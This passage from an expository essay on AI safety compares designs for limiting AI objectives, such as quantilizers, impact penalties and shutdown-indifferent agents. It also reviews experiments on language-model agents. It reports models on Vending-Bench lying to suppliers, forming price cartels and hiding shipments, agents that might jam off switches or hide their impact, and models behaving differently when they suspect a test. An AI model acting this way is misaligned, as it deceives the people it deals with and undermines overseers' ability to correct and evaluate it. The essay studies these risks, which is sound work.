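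The risk can be much higher if the choices are steps in a single plan. Suppose a takeover needs six steps, and a person in a position to take each one would do so with a probability of one in ten, so the whole sequence has a one-in-a-million chance. If each step has the highest expected utility of the options at that point, it fills the best tenth by itself, and a machine that quantilizes step by step takes all six with certainty without breaking the bound at any of them. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Designers can avoid this by treating the whole plan as one choice, which lowers the chance of takeover to at most 1 in 100,000. The machine then does about as well as people do in the best tenth of their attempts at the whole job, which leaves it much less room to improve on them than choosing well at every step would.

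Choosing a source for the trusted distribution is also hard. It could come from records of what people do, or from a generative model, which learns to produce more material like its training data. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn warns that using such a model can remove the formal guarantee about how much worse than ordinary human behaviour the results could be. It can also mean sampling from the actions of very capable agents, some of which may be deceptive. He thinks the method probably can't compete with using a bigger model and training it for longer. A model has to produce and score about ten answers for each one it uses to choose from its best tenth, and about a hundred to choose from its best hundredth.

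Taylor's design partly avoids the problem Armstrong raised. Building a maximizer is an excellent way for a satisficer to pass its threshold. A quantilizer will rarely build one if people rarely do, because the bound applies to that action too. But some engineers are employed to write powerful optimizing software. If 5 per cent of the actions in the trusted distribution consisted of building such a system, and all of them ranked in the best tenth, a quantilizer choosing from that tenth would pick one of them half the time. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents, so its successors, like a satisficer's, may lack its limit on effort.

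### Quantilizers in practice

Everitt and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analysed a simpler relative of Taylor's design, for an agent that sees misleadingly high rewards in a few states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those where the observed reward passed a set threshold, and stays there. In their example, a robot sees an inflated reward in the shower. If the shower is one of 100 states that pass the threshold, the robot ends up stuck there 1 per cent of the time, whereas a maximizer would head for it if it showed the highest reward. Their theorem shows that the agent loses little true reward over time when corrupt states are a small share of the total. Because the agent must visit every state first, the design is a bad choice where a single visit could do lasting harm.

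*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested small trained agents in three games, each scored on a poor proxy for the real aim. In one, a car had to get out of a valley but was rewarded for how far to the right it was. In another, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players could pile up points by trapping the ball so that it kept bouncing between two bumpers. Carey compared agents trained to maximize the proxy with quantilizers trained on the best-scoring human demonstrations and with agents that imitated all the demonstrations.

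The maximizers exploited the stand-in in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, and the robot leaned over until it fell. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every game. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game for which the theory offered a guarantee. Even there the theorem does not strictly apply, because a trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one and learns from a sample of human play. None of these agents could have built a successor, so the experiments did not test the main worry about the design.

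Carey's theoretical results also involve unboundedness in the mathematical sense, but of what the designers value rather than of the agent's utility function. Taylor's guarantee assumes a limit on how much better an action can turn out than the stand-in suggests. Without that limit, demonstrators could do frequent small harm and still look fine on average because they very occasionally do enormous good, and a quantilizer might copy the harm without the good. Carey proves that if the hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only pure imitation comes with any guarantee.

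### Penalties for side effects

Instead of making the machine choose less forcefully, designers could add a penalty to its goal for changing the world, an approach that Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein call low-impact AI. In its simplest form, the machine maximizes

score = success at the task − μ × impact

where impact measures how far the world differs from the way it would have been if nobody had switched the machine on, and μ sets how much that difference counts.

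For example, a plan with a 99 per cent chance of making 32 paperclips might have an impact of 10, while a plan that uses every steel mill in the country has a 99.9999 per cent chance and an impact of 10 million. If success is worth 1, the machine chooses the modest plan as long as μ, the weight on impact, is more than about a billionth. If μ is above 0.099, even the modest plan is worth less than doing nothing, and the machine makes no paperclips. The values of μ that work therefore span a factor of about a hundred million. The range is this wide because the task is limited, so extra checks can add little to the chance of success.

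Impact is hard to measure. Suppose the task is to cure a woman who would otherwise have died on Friday. Everything she does after Friday counts as the machine's impact, so it could reduce its penalty by curing her and then making sure she died anyway. The designers could exempt the cure from the penalty, but they would also have to exempt her return to work, her children's happiness and every other effect they welcomed. That leads back to the problem of writing down everything people care about. For small jobs the measure can be crude, since almost any reasonable one would count seizing a nation's steel mills as a larger impact than using a box of wire. For a job meant to change the world, the penalty either obstructs the job or has to be so weak that it also allows many other changes.

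An impact penalty makes further resources count against the machine once they stop helping much. It also handles successors better than a threshold does. If impact is measured against a world where the machine never ran, everything a successor does counts, including what it does after the first machine has stopped. The machine therefore has a reason to build only successors it expects to stay within bounds, though it may predict their behavior badly.

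The penalty does not limit effort, however. A maximizer will work as hard to reduce its impact as to complete its task, and can never be sure that the impact is small enough. If people would react strongly to learning what the machine had done, their reaction would also count as impact, so the machine would have a reason to keep them from finding out.

### Deadlines and boundaries

Limits on time and place narrow the scope of an agent's task, as in Drexler's services and the machine with one warehouse to fill by Friday. If seizing the steel industry would take a month, that machine has no reason to start, because it could not finish before the deadline.

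Within its limits, though, the machine still pursues its objective just as forcefully. A spatial limit may achieve little, as with Bostrom's superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. A deadline rules out slow plans but may favour reckless ones, as the hurry did in Russell's cancer example.

A strict deadline also makes the machine indifferent to everything afterwards. If a second factory would help by Friday, it may build one that goes on making paperclips on Saturday, because adding an off switch would take time and nothing that happens on Saturday affects its score. The second factory would have the deadline in its own goal only if a further rule required it. A reader who replied to Armstrong had a similar worry that a satisficer's "minions" might carry on unsupervised after the satisficer had what it needed.

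Limiting an agent to a short time horizon would make it less useful for long projects. People could divide a ten-year research programme into day-long jobs, but the person or machine choosing the jobs would still need a ten-year horizon.

### Agents that compare only futures of equal length

Elliott Thornley, who also helped develop the plan for risk-averse AIs, has a proposal for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses its button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out one of Thornley's theorems about why this is hard. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to get afterward. Only an agent that is exactly indifferent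 between the two has no reason to interfere, and almost any change in its prospects would end that indifference.

Thornley's solution is to give the agent no preference between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. This differs from indifference. Someone who cannot choose between a career in law and one in music may still be unable to choose after the law firm adds £500 to its offer. If they had valued the two careers equally, the extra money would have decided it. Thornley's agent similarly lacks a preference between any shorter future and any longer one, whatever each contains, but it has ordinary preferences between futures of the same length.

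Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips. It could jam its off switch, but in that time it could make ten paperclips instead.

| | Chance of shutdown tonight | Paperclips if shut down tonight | Paperclips if shut down in a week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 90 per cent | 100 | 700 | 160 |
| Jam the switch | 10 per cent | 90 | 690 | 630 |

An ordinary maximizer looks at the last column and jams the switch. Thornley's agent ignores the chances of running for each length of time and compares its options only for runs of the same length. If it is going to run until tonight, leaving the switch alone gives it 100 paperclips instead of 90, and if it is going to run for a week, 700 instead of 690. Jamming the switch means fewer paperclips in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone. Thornley proves that an agent with such preferences, if it also meets some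 conditions he expects any competent agent to meet, will never resist shutdown when resisting uses up something it could have put towards its goals.

Thornley thinks such preferences would be easier to train than good values, because they don't depend on anything as complicated as what people want. During training, the agent earns less reward if it keeps choosing futures of the same length, and it cannot see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it learns to choose between lengths at random. Thornley and his co-authors tried this on simple reinforcement learning agents in 2025 and found that it worked well in that setting. The shutdown theorem applies to agents that meet its conditions, and experiments with simple agents can show only that training can produce something close to those preferences on a small scale.

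Thorstad doubts that the problem needs such an unusual solution. He notes that some natural responses reject one of Thornley's six assumptions, that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the button. He also describes how his dog picks things up on walks and drops them when he asks, though it would otherwise prefer to eat them. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running unless someone asked it to stop. Thornley doubts that training can make such a preference reliable in a very capable system, and he offers his design as a further safeguard in case it can't.

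Thorstad also complains that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make systems perform worse. Thornley's design might have this problem. If a breakdown counted as a shutdown, a delivery van run by his agent would never stop for an oil change, because that takes time today and only affects how long the van lasts. Designers could define the length of the van's future by when somebody presses the shutdown button, so that a broken-down van has a long, unproductive future instead of a short one. But they would have to get that definition right.

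Under the proposal, an agent's objective can still be "unbounded" in all four senses. The agent may still prefer as many paperclips as possible for each length of time it might run, and it could seize the steel mills this afternoon if that meant more paperclips by tonight. The protection comes from people being able to stop the agent, so they need to notice the problem in time. The agent might also block its off switch unintentionally, for example by building a factory on top of the button because that was the best site, so Thornley suggests having several ways to switch it off.

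Successors are a harder case because paperclips made by a second machine after the first has shut down could still count towards the first one's goal, so the first may have a reason to build the second. Thornley replies that the easiest successor to make is an exact copy, which would have the same preferences and so would also allow shutdown. To make a capable machine without those preferences, the agent would probably need to run its own training process, which people could watch for, and it would face the problem of getting the new machine to do what it wanted. This reply is reassuring if the agent is not much more capable than people, but less so if it could solve that problem.

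### Tasks with several limits at once

Yudkowsky's task-directed AI, which does limited jobs and consults its user, combines several of these ideas. It still needs what he calls *mild optimization*, which is roughly Soares's idea of a system that does not try too hard. Satisficing and quantilizing are attempts to define this precisely. Limiting how long a machine thinks is not enough, because one of its first plans could be to build something that thinks for longer.

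| Design | Sense of "unbounded" it removes | Does the limit reach successors? | Main loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | Effort | No | Results above the threshold |
| Quantilizer | Effort | Only if building unlimited successors is rare in the trusted distribution | Results that people almost never achieve |
| Impact penalty | More is always better | Yes, if it counts what they do | Large changes, including good ones |
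| Deadline or boundary | Scope | No | Long or wide-ranging projects |
| Equal-length comparisons | None | If they are copies | Care about how long the agent lasts |
| Task-directed AI | All except a missing ceiling on utility, if its parts work | Depends on its parts | Speed and independence from the user |

Several limits together can cover one another's gaps. Suppose the order is for 32 paperclips by Friday, from one box of wire, with a penalty for side effects. The deadline keeps the agent from checking its work indefinitely, the penalty discourages leaving a factory running on Saturday, and a user who reads the plan first might catch a method that neither limit rules out. The user could also miss something, especially if the plan is too complicated to follow. A maximizer would search for the plan that scored best under all the rules together, so it might exploit a gap that ordinary plans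 never touch.

A machine that chose mildly would be less likely to find such a gap, and a limited task makes it easier to choose mildly. People can make 32 paperclips, so a quantilizer could make them with *q* set to a half, and no action would become more than twice as likely as it was for a person. A cure for cancer is also a limited goal, but nobody knows how to find one. To get it from a machine, people would have to let it try plans that no human would have thought of, and the trusted distribution would be little help in judging which of those plans are safe.

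## What trained AI systems do with limited and open-ended objectives

Designing machines to stop once they have achieved enough is worth the drawbacks only if training would otherwise produce machines that don't stop. Developers do not write a utility function into a language model, so an open-ended goal would have to come from its instructions or its training. Training could produce one in at least three ways. The tasks could have no natural end, the reward could keep adding up for as long as the system continues, or the system could form an open-ended aim by itself that happens to do well on limited tasks.

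### How training could produce an open-ended goal

Developers may train systems directly on open-ended jobs such as running large organisations, as Ngo and colleagues expect. But a system can learn to do a job without coming to value what the job produces. A model trained to run shops may learn how good shopkeepers behave and use that knowledge only when asked to run a shop. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful, an objective with no natural end, yet the chatbots finish their answers and wait.

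A reward that accumulates can make a task endless even if the task was meant to end. Suppose a racing game gives 50 points for crossing the finishing line and 1 point for each target the player hits, and the targets keep reappearing. An agent that can hit one target a second earns more points by circling than by finishing whenever more than 50 seconds remain. Deducting 2 points for every second on the track would reverse this, because each second of circling would then lose a point overall. Carey's pinball agents also had a reward that accumulated. There is therefore better experimental evidence for this route than for the other two, although the experiments show agents repeating a trick that earns points inside a game, not seeking resources outside it.

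Some of the training that language models now receive does not reward them for accumulating anything. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the model's answer to a problem is right. According to *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), this method maximizes only the probability of a correct answer, which cannot exceed 1. The paper also proves that the text a model writes before its answer can drift arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the expected reward, whereas training on a fixed set of examples limits the drift. The paper calls this drift "unbounded", but the term refers to the distance between two kinds of writing, not to a goal of getting more of something. The drift resembles the problem with the broom in one way, because a cap on the reward for a result does not limit the means used to reach it.

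The remaining route is the inner failure behind goal misgeneralization. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model that must handle many kinds of input may do better by searching for good answers than by memorizing them. A model that searches this way is called a *mesa-optimizer*, and its search objective only has to match the developers' objective on the training data.

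Suppose every training order is for 100 paperclips and every box holds exactly enough wire for 100. A model that wants 100 paperclips and a model that wants as many as possible will earn the same score. If some boxes held enough wire for 150, the second model would make too many, and developers could train this out of it by penalising the waste. But the textbook adds that a model that understood it was in training might hide such a goal to keep it.

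This argument shows only that an open-ended inner goal is possible, not that it is likely. The goal would have to do better in training than a simple habit such as stopping when the order is complete, persist despite any penalty for wasted effort, and still influence the model after the task was over. The textbook illustrates a mismatch with humans, whom evolution selected for leaving offspring but who pursue pleasure, love and curiosity. People can get enough of some things they pursue but never enough of others, so the example doesn't show whether training would tend to produce limited or open-ended goals.

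### Keeping a quantity near its target

One way to look for open-ended behaviour is to give a model a goal that it can overshoot. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) did this with two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four text-only simulations that they built, inspired by biology and economics. At each step, a model read the current state and all its earlier actions and rewards, then replied with one or two numbers. Each model played each simulation ten times, for 100 steps each time.

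In one simulation, two models each had to keep a single level near a target while random changes pushed the level up and down. Each unit a model consumed raised the level and earned 1 point. Once the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the gap. Both models mostly succeeded, and their rare failures did not escalate.

They did much worse with two independent levels, each with its own target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began adding to one whether it needed more or not, and that level finished 227 units too high. In another, it consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount by 5, with only a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units in a single step. The level it was raising ended almost 11,000 units above its target of 100.

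The model was not maximizing its total score, although its behavior resembles that of a paperclip maximizer. Under the simulation's formulas, consuming 325 units in one step earned it 325 points but incurred a penalty of about 109,840. An agent maximizing its total score would have stopped long before that step. The model was either pursuing consumption alone, despite the penalties, or not pursuing a goal at all.

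Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations, including a simpler one they call self-imitation. A language model continues patterns in the text it reads, which includes its own earlier actions, so after 15, 20 and 25 it may write 30 because that continues the series. This run fits that explanation well. In all the steps the paper prints, the model also kept the other level within 10 units of its target, so it had not forgotten how the task worked.

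The other common explanations account for less of the models' behavior. The models could have taken the reward for consumption to mean that more was better, but they coped with the simulation with a single level, which had the same reward. If they had been trying to do well on the test, they would have avoided the penalties. The task was also made up almost entirely of numbers, which left little to role-play.

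In a simulation of a renewable food supply, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much for the stock to regrow properly, while GPT-4o mini took too little. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and then took 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation, although by the simulation's formula it could have taken 5 every time without the stock falling. A model with a general bias towards more would have taken the extra food.

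The last simulation had two deliberately open-ended goals. The model could harvest up to 10 units per step, divided between two totals, and each further unit in a total earned less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began reasonably and then put everything into one total, which reached 1,076 while the other stayed at 154. Its harvests earned about 254 points over the whole run. An even split would have earned about 337 and avoided an imbalance penalty that reached 460 points on the final step alone.

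Here the wording of the instructions did matter. The models improved when Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a hint to balance the objectives, but they still failed in some runs. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also hypothesize that training teaches models to add their objectives together. If each unit of either good always counted as 1, ten units of one would score the same as five of each, so a model could ignore one good without lowering its total. This would be a fault in how the model combined its goals, whether or not those goals had limits.

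Only the runaway levels bear directly on open-endedness, and they are evidence about behaviour more than about the models' goals. Pihlakas and Kuriakose's paper makes no claim about the mechanism, but their forum post, *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, suggests that the models' underlying mechanisms are still biased towards a single, unbounded objective. A later research plan, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, makes the more modest claim that models "occasionally" flip into this mode. It is hard to say how often, because the earlier paper prints selected extracts and gives no overall failure rates. Some runs succeeded from start to finish.

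Related work on *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal, also gives little sign that agents seek more and more over time. In one experiment from *Technical Report* (2025), agents had to switch goals after a long phase of pursuing an instrumental one. All except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, more by failing to do what the new goal required than by actively working against it.

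### A year of running a vending machine

Vending-Bench gives models an open-ended objective. Backlund and Petersson designed the original version to test whether agents could stay coherent through a long job made up of simple steps (*Vending-Bench*, 2025). They noted that such a job involves acquiring capital and managing resources, abilities that could also be used for harm.

*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' test, gives a model $500 and a vending machine in a simulated San Francisco. Over a simulated year, the model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with complaints. Its instructions are to maximize profits, and they state that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year. The objective resembles the order for as many paperclips as possible in one warehouse by Friday, because in both cases more is always better but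 only the amount in one place at one time counts.

The table gives average balances and examples of conduct from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). In the "arena" version, several models compete from the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
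| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and made it a policy to hide duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs rules out confusion by counting a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. For instance, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these lower figures were what its previous supplier had charged.

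*ManagerBench* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Many models chose harmful actions to achieve operational goals. When then asked to rate how harmful the options were, the models broadly agreed with human judges, so they had chosen these actions despite recognising the harm.

The instructions are a better explanation. A model told that only its bank balance will count may take this as permission to bargain dishonestly. It may also be playing a part, since the instructions name it Charles Paxton and the simulation includes suppliers who try to cheat it. Many stories about business include a trader who bluffs about rival offers.

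The models all had the same objective, so its open-endedness cannot explain the differences between them. GPT-6 Astra earned more than GPT-6 Sol without lying, so pursuing as much money as possible does not require dishonesty, even in a market that rewards it. This supports Thorstad's point that an agent's other values matter too.

Vending-Bench has no version with a limited objective, so it is also unclear whether one would have made the models more honest. A model told to finish the year with exactly $5,000 could still save money by inventing a rival's quote. The lies are therefore mainly evidence about how the objective was specified. It leaves out honesty, and only some models are honest without being told to be.

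*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of an objective. Its benchmark has 828 cases in five economic settings, with matched versions to separate three sources of pressure: a user who asks for something harmful, other parties who push for it, and the agent's own pursuit of a performance target. All eight models tested committed violations, at overall rates from 8.5 to 40.6 per cent. These rates combine the three sources, so they do not show how much of the harm came from the target. A performance target may also be either limited or open-ended.

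### Expansion and ability

The behaviour closest to resource capture comes from an earlier arena round with Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which the business magazine Inc. Russia describes. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, waited for its rivals to agree, and cut its price to $2.14. When Opus 5 matched the cut, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the management and asked for a penalty. Opus 5 started a wholesale business, offered rivals discounts if they kept to the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second vending machine, although its task was to run one.

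One would expect an agent that always prefers more profit to add a second machine, since the first might have been enough to meet a limited sales target. However, Opus 5 only planned the second machine, and the plan would also fit a model that was playing an ambitious entrepreneur. Adding a machine is also much less extreme than taking everything within reach.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra made. The balances measure skill much more than how strongly a model pursues money, because a model that ends with $9,000 may have pursued it just as strongly as one that ends with $15,000.

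Larger and more realistic businesses are harder still. In *AutoVend* (2026), a single agent manages 20 machines in places such as factories and campuses, and pays for every visit to restock them. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules for ordering stock. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models invent businesses and compete for the most profit in the real world. The 15 businesses it lists had made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total. One of them, which sold short-notice funeral programmes, had lost $503. A system with an open-ended aim still can't take resources if it doesn't know how to get them.

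### When the model suspects a test

All these results could change if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead on Vending-Bench 2 with $16,484, while Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. Fable 5.2 recognised the test and even recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customer complaints as exam questions. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks its caution was only part of the reason for its low score.

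A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more honest than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative experiment posted on LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line at the start of the instructions saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment took a few days and covered one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect.

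Anthropic's newest models often appear to be aware that they are being tested. In the company's own audits, a judge looked for signs that a model had privately treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The judge found strong signs in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema (2026), who discusses these audits in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

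In Vending-Bench, a model may behave well because it thinks examiners are watching, or lie freely because it thinks the suppliers are not real. The researchers acknowledge that the models in the round with Opus 5 knew they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people usually understand the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do. Earlier in the year, after Opus 4.6 had fixed the price of bottled water, the ethicist Henry Shevlin told Sky News that models now have "a pretty good grasp on their situation" (quoted in Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*).

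Another problem is that the test, even if better disguised, cannot distinguish a model whose goal is money from one whose goal is a high score on a test of making money. Both will try to end the year with as much money as possible. Their goals differ in scope, because the score is settled when the year ends and money stays useful afterwards, but the simulation stops at the point where the models would begin to behave differently.

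### A wrong goal or no goal

The thought experiments assume that a machine with a bad goal will pursue it consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues tested a version of this assumption by asking models the same questions many times and examining how their errors varied. They divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. Suppose two archers miss the centre of a target by 10 centimetres with every shot, so each has a squared error of 100. One always hits the same spot to the right, so the error is all bias. The other hits the right and the left equally often, so the average is in the centre and the error is all variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *incoherence*, which is 0 for the first archer and 1 for the second. The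 paperclip maximizer would score close to 0 because it reliably does the wrong thing.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and multiple-choice questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Longer attempts were also more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate, so the extra reasoning that harder questions need doesn't fully explain the pattern.

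Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions their errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias shrank faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

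Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This agrees with Amodei's criticism of the single-minded agent, and several of the researchers, like Amodei, have ties to Anthropic. They treat confusion as their main finding rather than as a rival explanation to rule out. Some of the variation in the model's answers to the knowledge questions could come from the prompt, because the examples shown to the model changed between attempts.

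Their measure may miss some coherent behaviour. For open-ended safety questions, which have no single right answer, they measured how much the answers varied in meaning. An agent that consistently wanted to avoid being switched off might argue, bargain or hide on different attempts, so its answers would vary a great deal. Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection differently almost every time, but this alone cannot show whether it had no aim or was expressing one aim in different ways.

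Engineers can also reduce incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If a model's error consists of 20 units of squared bias and 80 of variance, its incoherence is 0.8. Averaging 32 answers would cut the variance to 2.5 and the incoherence to about 0.11, leaving mostly consistent errors. An agent that acts in the world can seldom do this, because it cannot take an action 32 times and keep the average, but the researchers expect other methods of correcting errors to have a similar effect.

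The results bear only indirectly on open-ended goals. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a clear right answer to measure bias, and every such task has an end. They also did not test misspecified goals, since they believe the objectives in their tasks matched what people wanted. They divide bias further into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. More capable models may close the first gap and become less erratic without narrowing the second, so Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent error would come to dominate where designers have specified an objective badly. In Carey's valley game, for example, a more capable driver with the same faulty reward would park on the right-hand hill more reliably rather than drive to the finish.
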